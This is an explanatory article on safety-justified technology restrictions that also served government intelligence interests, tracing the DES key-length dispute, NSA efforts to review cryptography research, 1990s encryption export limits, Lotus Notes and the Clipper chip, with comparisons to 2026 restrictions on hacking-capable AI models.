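# Technology restrictions justified by safety that also protected governments' intelligence and military advantages

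## How a safety restriction can also protect a state's advantage

Governments have often restricted a technology, arguing that criminals, terrorists or hostile states could do great harm with it, while keeping the unrestricted version for their own police, soldiers or spies. Through the 1990s the United States limited exports of strong encryption, and until May 2000 it deliberately added error to the GPS signals that civilians received. In 2026 similar limits began to cover AI models that can break into computer systems. Such restrictions can make the public safer, but they can also keep a government ahead of its rivals in espionage or war, and officials have not always mentioned this second effect.

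### Attacker advantage

The usual case for such a restriction depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence. Scholars of military strategy speak of the "offense-defense balance", which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on AI and computer security, defines by comparing what each side must invest to win. When a technology helps attackers more than defenders, harms become more likely or more damaging, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks.

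Biology is a common example of a field where attackers have the advantage. A pathogen copies itself, while a cure takes a long time to develop and for many viruses does not exist. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for how states should handle advanced AI, makes this argument and extends it to power grids and water plants. Their operators often leave software unpatched for years, because the machinery cannot stop or because the software's maker has gone out of business, and an intruder needs only one flaw that the operator has missed. A tool that finds such flaws is much less of a threat to a browser such as Chrome, which its maker updates frequently. The attacker's advantage therefore depends on the target as well as the technology, so a government's claim that a technology favors attackers can be true for water plants but false for browsers.

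*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends spreading technology that favours defenders and restricting technology that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. It cites as precedent that great powers have long denied terrorists fissile material, chemical weapons and biological agents. Several of those powers kept their own nuclear arsenals throughout.

Whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders varies by field. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that when scientists decide whether to publish, it matters whether defenders have an adequate countermeasure and whether attackers would discover the knowledge anyway. They argue that publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, but that publishing AI research may not. Restrictions also vary in strictness. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders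 better access to AI than attackers, distinguishes between promoting access, managing it and denying it by default.

### How a state comes to exempt itself

A state exemption lets the government, or one of its agencies, keep the full capability that a restriction denies to others. Rules on radio jammers, which drown out other signals, can include such an exemption. The US radio regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2020), warned in a public alert that jammers can block emergency calls and endanger public safety communications. Nobody may use one in a business, classroom, home or vehicle. Local police had no independent authority to use them, but federal law enforcement agencies did in limited cases.

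The FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act* (2026), a ruling on jammers that disable drones, traces the US government's exemption from jamming restrictions to two laws. In 1990 Congress provided that "no person" may wilfully interfere with licensed radio communications, and US courts presume that "person" does not include the federal government unless Congress shows that it meant otherwise. The 1968 law that let the FCC regulate interfering devices explicitly excluded devices for government use. A Senate report explained that this clause protected the military departments, which had active programmes to develop jamming equipment. The 2026 ruling extended the government's immunity to contractors acting for federal agencies and to local police acting against drones under a new federal statute.

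Safety restrictions commonly exempt government or military uses. US law bars private people from possessing machine guns, apart from those lawfully owned before 19 May 1986, but federal, state and local agencies may have them under *Transfer and possession of machine guns*, a regulation of the federal firearms bureau, ATF. In *USA v. Kittson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld a man's conviction under the ban. The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* discusses.

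A state gains a lead when it bans a tool but exempts itself, because fewer others hold the tool while the state's own supply is unaffected. With fewer holders, the public faces fewer attackers and the state's intelligence service faces fewer rivals. Restrictions on a protective technology such as encryption work differently, because the state is itself one of the attackers that the technology protects against. Officials may want to stop criminals from hiding their messages, but the same limit also leaves foreign messages easier for the state to read.

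Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured both effects in one case. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China and Russia. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the excluded ones, and the share that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so this is stronger evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers than that attacks became rarer. Mosk also concludes that the restricted release created a gap in software security between countries. A company imposed the restriction rather than a government, but Mosk compares its effect to that of an export control.

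### Some technical terms

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and key length is the number of bits in it. Each added bit doubles the work of trying every key, so sixteen extra bits make the search 65,536 times longer. Much of governments' interest in key length comes from signals intelligence, which means gathering intelligence by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) does most of this work.

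An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a foreign country or to a foreign person, even one living in the exporting country. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the US Department of Commerce required licences for two AI models in June 2026, and that the requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States. They conclude that access to the most capable models is now a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days.

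A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Governments and brokers pay a lot for the best ones. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, cite a broker's reported offer of $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024. Such a price buys exclusive, working access, which a fix would end, so a government that owns a zero-day has a reason not to tell the manufacturer.

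Gated access means offering an AI model only to approved users, through the developer's own servers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The UK AI Security Institute warns that open release can spread harmful capabilities irreversibly and that users can easily remove the safeguards, whereas the developer of a closed model controls every point of access. But gated access may not stay useful for long. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the institute put the best open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

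### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 paper by the economist Bruce Yandle, explains how one rule can serve two purposes. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, asked why industries so often supported costly regulation of themselves. He based his answer on laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. Regulators were content too, since the laws were easy to administer. Yandle thought such efforts succeed best when they form around a real and widely shared public concern.

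Sixteen years later, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* added that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. A bootlegger benefits from a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but a ban on drinking it would ruin his trade. Yandle's favourite case was the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, whether or not it burned high-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states did too, because the rule removed much of the advantage of burning cleaner western coal.

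Governments can be bootleggers as well. Yandle put the European Union in that role during climate negotiations because it resisted a trading scheme that would have cut American costs. With a restricted technology, the bootlegger may be an agency of the government that writes the rule. An intelligence service does not have to pay for influence, since it may already be present when officials draft the restriction, and it can classify its reasons. Its motives may also be more mixed. Yandle's bootleggers are "simply in it for the money", while an intelligence officer can sincerely believe that a restriction protects both the public and the agency's sources.

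### Three kinds of control and five tests

Restrictions that preserve a state's lead differ in what the government admits:

- In an openly military control, the government states a military or intelligence purpose in public.
- In a mixed-motive control, the restriction serves both public safety and a state advantage, and both are known at the time. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* is a plain case. Congress listed terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the reasons for export controls, and beside them the aim "to preserve the qualitative military superiority of the United States".
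- In a concealed-motive control, officials defend the restriction as public safety while they hide or deny a state advantage that shaped it. The word "shaped" matters, because an agency can also benefit by luck from a rule that it had no part in.

Sorting a restriction into one of these kinds means finding out why officials acted, which courts have long found difficult. In *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp.* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Chicago suburb's refusal to rezone land for low- and moderate-income housing, allegedly out of racial prejudice. The justices observed that public bodies rarely act from a single concern, and they pointed judges to the sequence of events, departures from normal procedure, and the minutes and reports of the time. The suburb won, partly because it had zoned the area for single-family houses since 1959, long before the developer appeared.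 *Private Speech, Public Purpose*, which Elena Kagan wrote in 1996 before she became a Supreme Court justice, argues that legislatures can easily offer a false reason and that courts struggle to discover the real one. Objective tests can stand in for a direct inquiry into motive, and five of them suit restrictions on technology.

1. Who asked for the rule, and who could veto its relaxation? An agency that gains from a restriction and can block any change to it is in the bootlegger's position, whoever defends the rule in public.
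2. Did the state exempt itself? A yes proves little, as machine guns show. The shape of the exemption is more telling. It may cover everyone with a protective job, or only the agencies that spy and fight.
3. Did internal papers give the public reason? These are the best evidence of concealment and the slowest to arrive, because a government can keep them secret for decades. Until they appear, their absence proves nothing either way.
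4. Did the rule change when the danger changed, or when the state's needs did? Foreign supply is a useful clock. Congress acknowledged in the 2018 export-control statute that controls by one country on items widely available abroad are generally less effective. A control that long outlives its usefulness needs another explanation, though bureaucratic inertia is sometimes the right one.
5. Would a narrower rule have protected the public as well? The scrubber mandate fails here, since a limit on emissions would have let plants clean the air more cheaply. Hindsight is a hazard with this test: officials may have had no way of knowing that the narrower rule would work.

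### An invented example

Suppose a company invents a hand-held scanner that sees through walls. Burglars use it to find empty houses, and after a run of break-ins the interior minister bans private sales, citing burglary. The minister does not mention that the scanner also reveals hidden microphones, including those the country's intelligence service has planted in the walls of foreign embassies.

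The minister first proposed to ban sales only to people with criminal records. The intelligence service asked for the ban to cover everyone, and obtained a veto over any exception. Police and intelligence officers may keep their scanners, but fire brigades, which could use them to find people in smoke-filled buildings, may not. Three years later, builders begin selling a cheap foil that blocks the scanner, and burglars stop using the scanner, but the ban stays. In the ninth year the service switches to microphones that the scanner cannot detect, and the ministry lifts the ban within four months. From the start, the ministry could have allowed scanners that work only inside their registered owner's building, which would have been useless to burglars but still useful to an embassy. The service's original memorandum to the minister, made public when the archives eventually open, contains six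 pages about microphones and one line about burglary.

This was a concealed-motive control. Before the archives opened, an outsider could have suspected a second motive from the odd exemption, the missing narrower rule and the ban's survival after the foil, but could not have identified it. The memorandum establishes what that motive was. The same ban would have been a mixed-motive control if the minister had told parliament about the microphones as well as the burglaries, and an openly military one if the minister had defended it only as a protection for intelligence work.

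The burglaries, however, were real, and the ban probably prevented some of them for three years. A hidden motive does not show that the danger was unreal. Yandle's account gives a reason to expect a real danger, since a private interest does best behind a public concern that people actually have. The memorandum proves that the minister misled parliament and helps explain why the ban was so broad and lasted so long, but only evidence about burglars can show whether the country needed a ban.

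## The 56-bit encryption standard and the attempt to review research, 1972 to 1981

Until about 1970, the NSA had a near-monopoly on cryptography in the United States. Over the next decade, banks began to need encryption and university researchers began to publish on it. In response, the NSA helped design a cipher for public use, but privately pushed for a key short enough for a well-funded attacker to find. It also looked for ways to stop academics from publishing work that might help foreign governments protect their messages.

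### How the standard was made

In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM how to protect cash dispenser transactions. IBM already had a cipher called Lucifer, developed by its researcher Horst Feistel, and it set up a team under Walter Tuchman to adapt the idea for banking. In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS, now NIST), a civilian agency in the US Department of Commerce, began a computer security programme. It decided to adopt a single encryption algorithm, or set of scrambling rules, for unclassified federal data. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), a short public report on the NSA's part in the standard, NBS advertised for designs in May 1973, got few replies and advertised again in August 1974. After consulting the NSA, it chose IBM's entry.

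Besides judging the entries, the NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked on the cipher with him, according to the agency's top-secret history of the Cold War from the late 1990s. Its staff had disagreed about whether to help NBS. The risk for signals intelligence was that a good public cipher could spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was stealing information on a large scale from the telephone calls of the US government and defence companies, and the staff who wanted better encryption to protect American communications won.

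The staff then debated how to limit the damage to eavesdropping. One influential standard might drive competing products off the market and leave the NSA with fewer ciphers to worry about. Officials also wondered whether the standard could resist everything except a massive search through the possible keys, yet still be open to attack by someone with very expensive equipment. The agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. IBM's original cipher had used a 128-bit key, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study of US encryption policy.

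NBS issued the result in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It became the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world, and according to NIST's short history *Data Encryption Standard*, the American financial industry depended on it almost entirely.

The Senate committee looked into the NSA's role because critics suspected sabotage. According to its 1978 summary, the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but did not tamper with the design. The summary also said that IBM had made all the decisions and agreed that the key was more than adequate for commercial use. Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES would protect unclassified data for at least five to ten years. The summary did not mention that the NSA had wanted a 48-bit key or had hoped to leave an expensive attack open. When the NSA released its Cold War history in 2007, it blacked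 out the request for 48 bits and the objection to a public standard on intelligence grounds. A fuller release had made the 48-bit figure public by 2014, almost four decades after the negotiation.

### How long a search would take

DES encrypts data in blocks of 64 bits under a 56-bit key. The crudest way to break it is to take an intercepted message whose contents are partly known and try every key until one produces the right text. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University, the best-known critics of the standard, published a design for a machine that would do this in the magazine *Computer* in 1977. Their estimate runs as follows:

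1. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 72,000 trillion (7.2 × 10^16).
2. A purpose-built chip tests a million keys per second. The machine contains a million chips, so it tests a trillion (10^12) keys per second.
3. Dividing the number of keys by this speed gives about 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours, for a complete search. On average the right key turns up halfway through, after 10 hours.
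4. The machine costs about $20 million. Over a working life of five years that comes to roughly $11,000 a day, or about $5,000 for each key found.

On the same machine, a complete search of 64-bit keys would have taken 213 days. The 48-bit keys that the NSA first wanted would have taken less than five minutes.

Many specialists thought such a machine was further off. At an NBS workshop in August 1976, most participants estimated that building one would take two to ten years and $10 million to $12 million, and that a complete search would then take six months to ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could complete a search in a day. NBS officials estimated that a search would take 17,000 years on their existing machinery, but the critics were worried about special-purpose hardware. A second workshop concluded that the algorithm was sound, although NBS reported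 that some participants still considered the key too short.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, ended the argument about whether anyone could build a machine to break DES. Its machine cost less than $250,000, tested about 90 billion keys per second, and found a DES key in 56 hours after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. O'Reilly's *What Now?*, a textbook chapter, estimates that a 64-bit key would have taken the machine 768 days, scaling up from a three-day search for a 56-bit key.

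This machine was about one-eleventh as fast as the one Diffie and Hellman had designed and cost about one-eightieth as much, so it tested roughly seven times as many keys per second for each dollar. That is a small gain for 21 years in which chips became far cheaper. It suggests that the 1977 price estimate was too low, though the comparison is rough because the later machine was a single small one, built without the savings of mass production. Even at ten times the estimated price, a superpower's intelligence service could have afforded the 1977 design.

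It is not known whether the NSA ever built one. In July 1981 one of its lecturers told colleagues, in a text the Department of Defense has since released, that the agency knew of no way to break DES except trying all the keys. The lecturer said the agency was not breaking the cipher. On whether it could, the lecturer said, "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you." A yes or a no would have helped opponents judge how good the agency was.

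### The S-boxes

Critics also suspected that the NSA had hidden a trapdoor in the cipher, but the evidence suggests that it had not. DES contains eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The other steps only move bits around or add them together, which an attacker could undo with ordinary algebra, so the cipher's strength depends heavily on the numbers in the tables. IBM would not reveal all of its reasons for choosing those numbers. It said that the NSA had found sensitive information in its tests and had asked IBM not to discuss it.

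The likely reason emerged in the 1990s. Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits, compares the results within each pair, and uses the statistical pattern in the differences to work out the key. The method broke several other ciphers easily, but against full DES it needed about 2^47 chosen messages, which made it impractical. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, explained that the team had known of the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept its design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack and reduced the United States' lead in cryptography.

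Accounts differ on how much the NSA contributed to the design of the cipher's substitution tables, called S-boxes. Coppersmith described the work as IBM's, and the Senate committee found that the NSA had assisted only "indirectly". The NSA wrote in its Cold War history that it had worked closely with IBM to strengthen the tables. Dickie George, an NSA official, went further at a security conference, saying that the agency "had to change the S-boxes" so that the cipher would withstand practical attacks (Route Fifty, *NSA reveals its secret*, 2011). None of these accounts describes a trapdoor, and researchers have not found one in decades of public study.

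The NSA helped to strengthen one part of DES and weakened another. The combination suited an agency that both protects American messages and reads foreign ones. Better S-boxes blocked shortcuts that a skilled attacker without much money might have used, while the shorter key made trying every key cheaper for a state that could afford the hardware. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in July 1977, later described a similar aim to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), a computer scientist who wrote a history of the dispute for Stanford's alumni magazine. Inman said the standard was supposed to protect people and companies from everyone except a country with "a dedicated effort and capability to break the codes".

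In a January 1979 speech, however, Admiral Inman publicly called it "totally false" that the NSA had intervened in the development of DES and tampered with it to weaken it. His denial was fair regarding the S-boxes, but it was misleading at best about the key length, as Corrigan-Gibbs also concludes.

### The campaign to limit research

While the dispute over DES went on, academics made discoveries that the NSA had considered its own. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT developed a practical version, RSA, in 1977. By the NSA's account, government cryptologists had found the same technique five years earlier and still treated it as secret. The NSA had reviewed Rivest's application for a research grant, but the wording was so general that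 the agency "did not spot the threat". After *Scientific American* described RSA that August, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

The NSA "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public", according to its history. One idea was to use the arms-export rules, under which cryptographic equipment counted as munitions. Joseph Meyer, an employee who favoured this idea, acted on it alone in July 1977 by writing to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. He warned that publishing papers on encryption might break the export rules. The letter did not mention the NSA, but reporters at *Science* soon discovered that Meyer worked there.

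Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that publication was legal but added that the university could not go to jail in his place. Hellman gave the talk and also presented the work of two graduate students, who stood silently on the stage because a prosecution would have been harder on them. Nobody was charged. The Senate committee later concluded that no NSA official had prompted Meyer's letter, which agrees with the agency's secret history. But the committee's summary did not mention that the NSA had been internally considering the same use of the export rules.

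The government had firmer legal power over patents. It could forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if publication might harm national security. In the spring of 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order after applying for a patent on an encryption device. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the penalties for violating it were a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The Patent Office did not say why it had issued the order, when the order would end or how to appeal.

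Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. The NSA itself was divided over this order. According to an internal article quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, neither the agency's research directorate nor its communications-security directorate thought the scrambler should be classified. Both orders drew protests, and the government withdrew the one against Davida in June 1978 and the one on the scrambler in October.

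### What each side argued

Hellman set out the academics' case in a memo to Stanford's lawyer. He conceded that secrecy about cryptography had helped the Allies in the Second World War, but noted that there had been no commercial need for encryption in the 1940s. Now that computers held so much personal and financial information, he argued, weak commercial encryption was itself a threat to national security. Other researchers defended an absolute freedom to publish and feared that even polite requests for restraint would discourage people from working on cryptography. They also pointed out that nobody could draw a clear line between cryptography and ordinary mathematics, and the 1981 lecturer at the NSA admitted that this was a real difficulty.

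The lecturer also said the NSA feared that if first-class American mathematicians studied code-breaking in public, the countries it was spying on would probably learn from them and improve their encryption. The lecturer thought it possible, but less likely, that academics would find ways to attack American ciphers. The Soviet Union already had sophisticated cryptography and would have gained little from some of this information, but other countries could have gained a great deal.

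In the autumn of 1977 Inman asked a committee of senior officials for options, and they offered three: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask for voluntary cooperation. One division of the agency preferred to do nothing, since a public fight would draw attention to weak ciphers and lead foreign governments to buy better ones. Inman first sought a law. A draft bill would have created a board that could suppress sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, and would have set prison terms of up to five years for violations. Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and research, and the bill failed.

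Inman then took the argument to the public in January 1979, in the same speech that contained his denial about DES. It was the first public speech by an NSA director. Inman warned of "serious dangers to our broad national interests" if cryptologic information spread without control, and said that signals intelligence depended on breaking at least some codes. He said the government might occasionally have to restrict very sensitive work, but he wanted to discuss with academics how to do it.

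### Voluntary review

That discussion had begun at Berkeley, where Admiral Inman and a hostile faculty talked at cross purposes for an hour. Then the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked the professors what they would do if Inman were telling the truth. They asked for an intermediary both sides could trust. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, agreed to convene a study group, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of basic research, agreed to pay for it.

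The group proposed a voluntary system in which researchers would send papers on cryptography for review before publication. A board of five, with NSA representatives in the minority, would read them. Davida wanted no controls at all, but Hellman, who had come to accept that the government had a legitimate interest, voted in favour. Review began in 1980 as a two-year trial. According to the National Research Council, it was still available in 1996, though Inman remembered it lasting about a decade before the growing use of encryption overwhelmed it. The system is the closest precedent for the NSA's request in 2026 that researchers pause work on AI code-breaking.

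Reviewers asked for few changes, and the National Research Council found no lasting chilling effect on research. The NSA even helped Shamir once to get a patent secrecy order lifted. But the small number of requests is weak evidence that the papers were harmless, because authors who expected an objection could choose not to submit. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) reports that the NSA had hoped the group would recommend legal restraints. When it did not, the government turned from controlling research to controlling products through export licences.

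The NSA also tried to gain influence through research funding. In 1980 it offered to replace the NSF as the funder of all unclassified cryptographic research, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that both agencies should continue to fund such research.

Foreign governments adopted the new methods more slowly than the NSA had projected, so the agency lost less than it had expected. Decades later Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same choice again, his main question would be how quickly the researchers could deliver systems that protected companies as well as the government. The theft of design data for the F-35 fighter had shown how much harm weak security outside government could do.

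### The two controls under the five tests

The 56-bit key was an unusual concealed-motive control, because officials presented DES as a protection for the public and never described the short key as a restriction. The NSA asked for the shorter key, while a civilian agency sponsored the standard and answered the critics. The state was exempt because it had the NSA's classified ciphers. The 1981 lecturer said that DES "was not designed to meet our high grade standards", although the director had approved it for some secret traffic. According to internal papers, one reason for limiting the standard's strength was to keep an attack possible, but Inman publicly denied that the NSA had weakened it. IBM had been ready to use 64 bits, which would have made a search through all possible keys take 256 times as long. The longer key would also have helped the traffickers and terrorists whom the NSA's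 staff worried about, so the shorter one had some public-safety justification, but officials did not offer it at the time.

The long use of the 56-bit key is poor evidence of a hidden motive. In 1987 the NSA itself proposed a more sophisticated replacement, but the banks had spent heavily on DES equipment and asked the agency to keep the standard.

The limits on research were closer to an openly military control, because Inman said they were meant to protect signals intelligence. The Davida order was an exception, since it was issued without a stated reason. The compulsory measures do poorly on the narrower-rule test, because voluntary review replaced a bill with prison penalties and the harm Inman had feared from open research was slow to appear. The limits were also easier to fight when officials were open about the motive. Davida got the secrecy order lifted within months, while critics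 of the key length spent two decades arguing with officials who would not discuss the main reason for it.

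## Encryption export limits and key escrow, 1991 to 2000

Once researchers could publish on cryptography largely as they pleased, the US government concentrated on controlling products. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but a company needed an export licence to sell strong encryption abroad. From 1993 the government also promoted key escrow, a system in which a third party holds copies of encryption keys so that the government can obtain them. In public, officials talked mostly about criminals and terrorists who might escape wiretaps, and less about the NSA's fear of losing access to foreign communications.

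### How the export rules worked

The State Department classed encryption as a munition and decided most exports case by case. It usually sent applications to the Defense Department and the NSA for review. The NSA had the main responsibility for export policy, as the legal scholar Michael Froomkin wrote in *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996).

The munitions label gave officials wide discretion over exports. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of its study of encryption policy, the State Department had no deadline for deciding on a munitions licence, could refuse one on very general grounds and could ignore whether foreign companies sold something similar. No court could review its decision. The Commerce Department, which licensed goods with both civilian and military uses, had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds for a refusal and had to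 consider foreign supply. Software companies therefore wanted their products on the Commerce Department's list.

In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association, an industry group, agreed on a quicker way to move mass-market software to the Commerce list. The software had to use either of two approved ciphers with a 40-bit key. The public-key methods that two computers use to agree on a key were limited to 512 bits. These methods need much longer numbers than ciphers do because an attacker has faster options than trying every value. The State Department published the conditions in a newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment.

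Some users could get stronger encryption. Banks could use encryption of any strength for financial transactions, because national security officials accepted that the world's financial system needed protection. American-controlled companies abroad usually got licences too, but foreign companies had more trouble. The National Research Council's committee heard that intruders had broken into a multinational's support offices in China and apparently copied documents and computer files. File encryption would have reduced the damage, but a licence was difficult to get because a Chinese company owned the site.

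The export limits also weakened encryption inside the United States, since few companies wanted to maintain two versions of a product. Netscape sold Americans a boxed web browser with 128-bit keys, but far more Americans used the version offered online, which had 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too.

After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council identified two purposes behind the export rules. One was to delay the global spread of strong encryption, which would preserve signals intelligence for longer. The other was to let the government monitor and influence commercial products, since companies seeking a licence had to show officials in detail what their products could do. Neither purpose had much to do with crime inside the United States, where Americans could legally buy any encryption.

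### Why 40 bits suited an eavesdropper

A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, which is 65,536 times fewer than a 56-bit DES key has. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA took eight days to find the 40-bit key that protected a test order to Netscape's online shop, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1996, an MIT undergraduate did the same with one $83,000 graphics computer. A year later, a successful search took 3.5 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's policy history, *Encryption Technology* (2001). At that speed, a search for a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years.

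An intelligence agency could have broken keys far faster with special hardware. The machine that Diffie and Hellman designed in 1977 would have tried every 40-bit key in about a second. They estimated that finding a 56-bit key would cost about $5,000, which implies about eight cents for a 40-bit key. An agency that scans foreign traffic often has to read a message to find out whether it is worth reading. At $5,000 per key, it can decrypt the messages of a few chosen targets, but at eight cents it can decrypt in bulk and search the results. It is not publicly known whether the NSA owned such a machine, and the estimate leaves out the cost of intercepting the messages.

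The NSA may not have calculated the 40-bit limit this way. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the figure and thought it was probably a political compromise. The Council also mentioned the common suspicion that the NSA only allowed the export of encryption it could easily break. It observed that if people always reasoned like that, companies and the government could never agree on an exportable level of encryption.

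### Lotus Notes

By 1996 foreign customers wanted more than 40 bits, and Lotus, a subsidiary of IBM, negotiated a compromise for its email and document-sharing program, Notes. Charlie Kaufman (1996), in *Re: Lotus Notes*, a mailing-list post from the program's developers, described how the international edition worked:

1. The program chooses a random 64-bit key to encrypt a message.
2. It encrypts 24 of the 64 bits with a public key that the US government has supplied. Only the government has the private key that can recover them.
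3. It attaches the result, called the Workfactor Reduction Field, to the encrypted message.
4. The recipient's program recalculates the field and refuses to decrypt the message if the field is missing or wrong. To get rid of the field, users would have to alter the software at both ends.

A thief who intercepted the message had to search 2^64 keys, while the US government could recover 24 bits of the key and search only 2^40, about 17 million times fewer. Foreign customers were therefore much safer than before from everyone except the US government. The North American edition used the full 64 bits and had no such field.

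Ray Ozzie, whose company developed Notes, publicly announced Lotus's arrangement at a security conference on 17 January 1996 and attacked the export rules there, according to the text of the announcement in *Ozzie on Notes Crater* (1996). According to the summary in IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996), Ozzie told the *Wall Street Journal* that the developers had been "desperate enough to try to negotiate".

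Many customers still did not know that the United States held part of the keys. In November 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that the Swedish users of Notes included 349 members of parliament and 15,000 tax officials. The head of data security at Sweden's defence department had been unaware of the arrangement, according to the translation in Metzger (1997), *RISKS 19.52*. Lotus could not say which American authorities held these parts. Kaufman (1999), *Re: more re Encryption Technology Limits Eased*, later replied to such complaints that the key belonged to the NSA, that it had "never been a secret", and that the deal was the best Lotus could get. A government can therefore permit full disclosure of a control and still benefit because most of the people it affects have never heard of it.

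### The Clipper chip

The US government began planning how to deal with domestic encryption under President George H. W. Bush. At the end of 1991, Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, wrote in a top-secret memo that Bush had approved a plan for the Justice Department to prepare a law on digital telephone networks first and deal with encryption about a year later. The memo became public in 1996 and is reproduced in *Bush Administration Memo on Digital Telephony*.

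In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government worried criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, and that the NSA hurriedly designed a chip that would let investigators decrypt calls. AT&T agreed to use the new chip, called Clipper, and the government agreed to buy a large number of the devices. An FBI briefing from February 1993, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) later obtained, set out a plan to buy 9,000 of them for $9 million, mainly with assets that the Justice Department had seized. According to the briefing, the NSA had developed Clipper at that department's request.

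The Clinton administration announced Clipper in April 1993. Nobody had to use it, but companies could export it freely, and officials hoped that government purchases would make it the standard. It encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, which takes about 17 million times as long to search for as a DES key. Investigators gained access as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a serial number and a permanent key of its own. It splits the permanent key into two halves and gives one to each of two escrow agents: NIST and an office of the Treasury. One half is useless without the other.
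2. When two people make a secure call, their chips agree on a temporary key for that call.
3. Each chip encrypts the temporary key (80 bits) with its permanent key. It adds its serial number (32 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short number computed from other data that reveals whether something has changed. It then encrypts all 128 bits with a "family key" that every Clipper chip shares.
4. The chip sends the result, called the Law Enforcement Access Field, ahead of the conversation. The chip at the other end will not decrypt anything until it has received a valid field.
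5. Investigators with a court order record the call. They open the field with the family key and read the serial number.
6. They present the serial number and their legal authority to the two agents, who each hand over half of the chip's permanent key. With the complete key the investigators can recover the temporary key, and with that the conversation.

Splitting each key between two escrow agents was a real safeguard, but both agents belonged to the executive branch. Froomkin pointed out that the agencies had also issued the procedures without a specific law or public comment, and could change them. Once investigators had a chip's permanent key, they could decrypt every call made with it. Intelligence agencies could also ask the agents for keys. The NSA had classified Skipjack, so outsiders could not test it. EPIC complained that this was the case even though Congress had passed a law in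 1987 to limit the agency's role in civilian standards.

In 1994 Blaze found a way around the access field. The NSA had provided a card with a related chip and agreed that he could publish the results of experiments on it. The receiving chip did not have the sender's permanent key, so it could verify only the checksum, not the serial number or the encrypted temporary key. The checksum was 16 bits long, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could try random fields on a chip until it accepted one, then send that field in place of the real one. The other party's equipment would work normally and Skipjack would protect the call, but investigators who opened the field would find nonsense.

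The flaw defeated the chip's purpose without weakening its cipher. But a criminal skilled enough to exploit it could have used encryption without escrow instead. The flaw probably damaged confidence in the NSA's secret design more than it could have hindered wiretaps.

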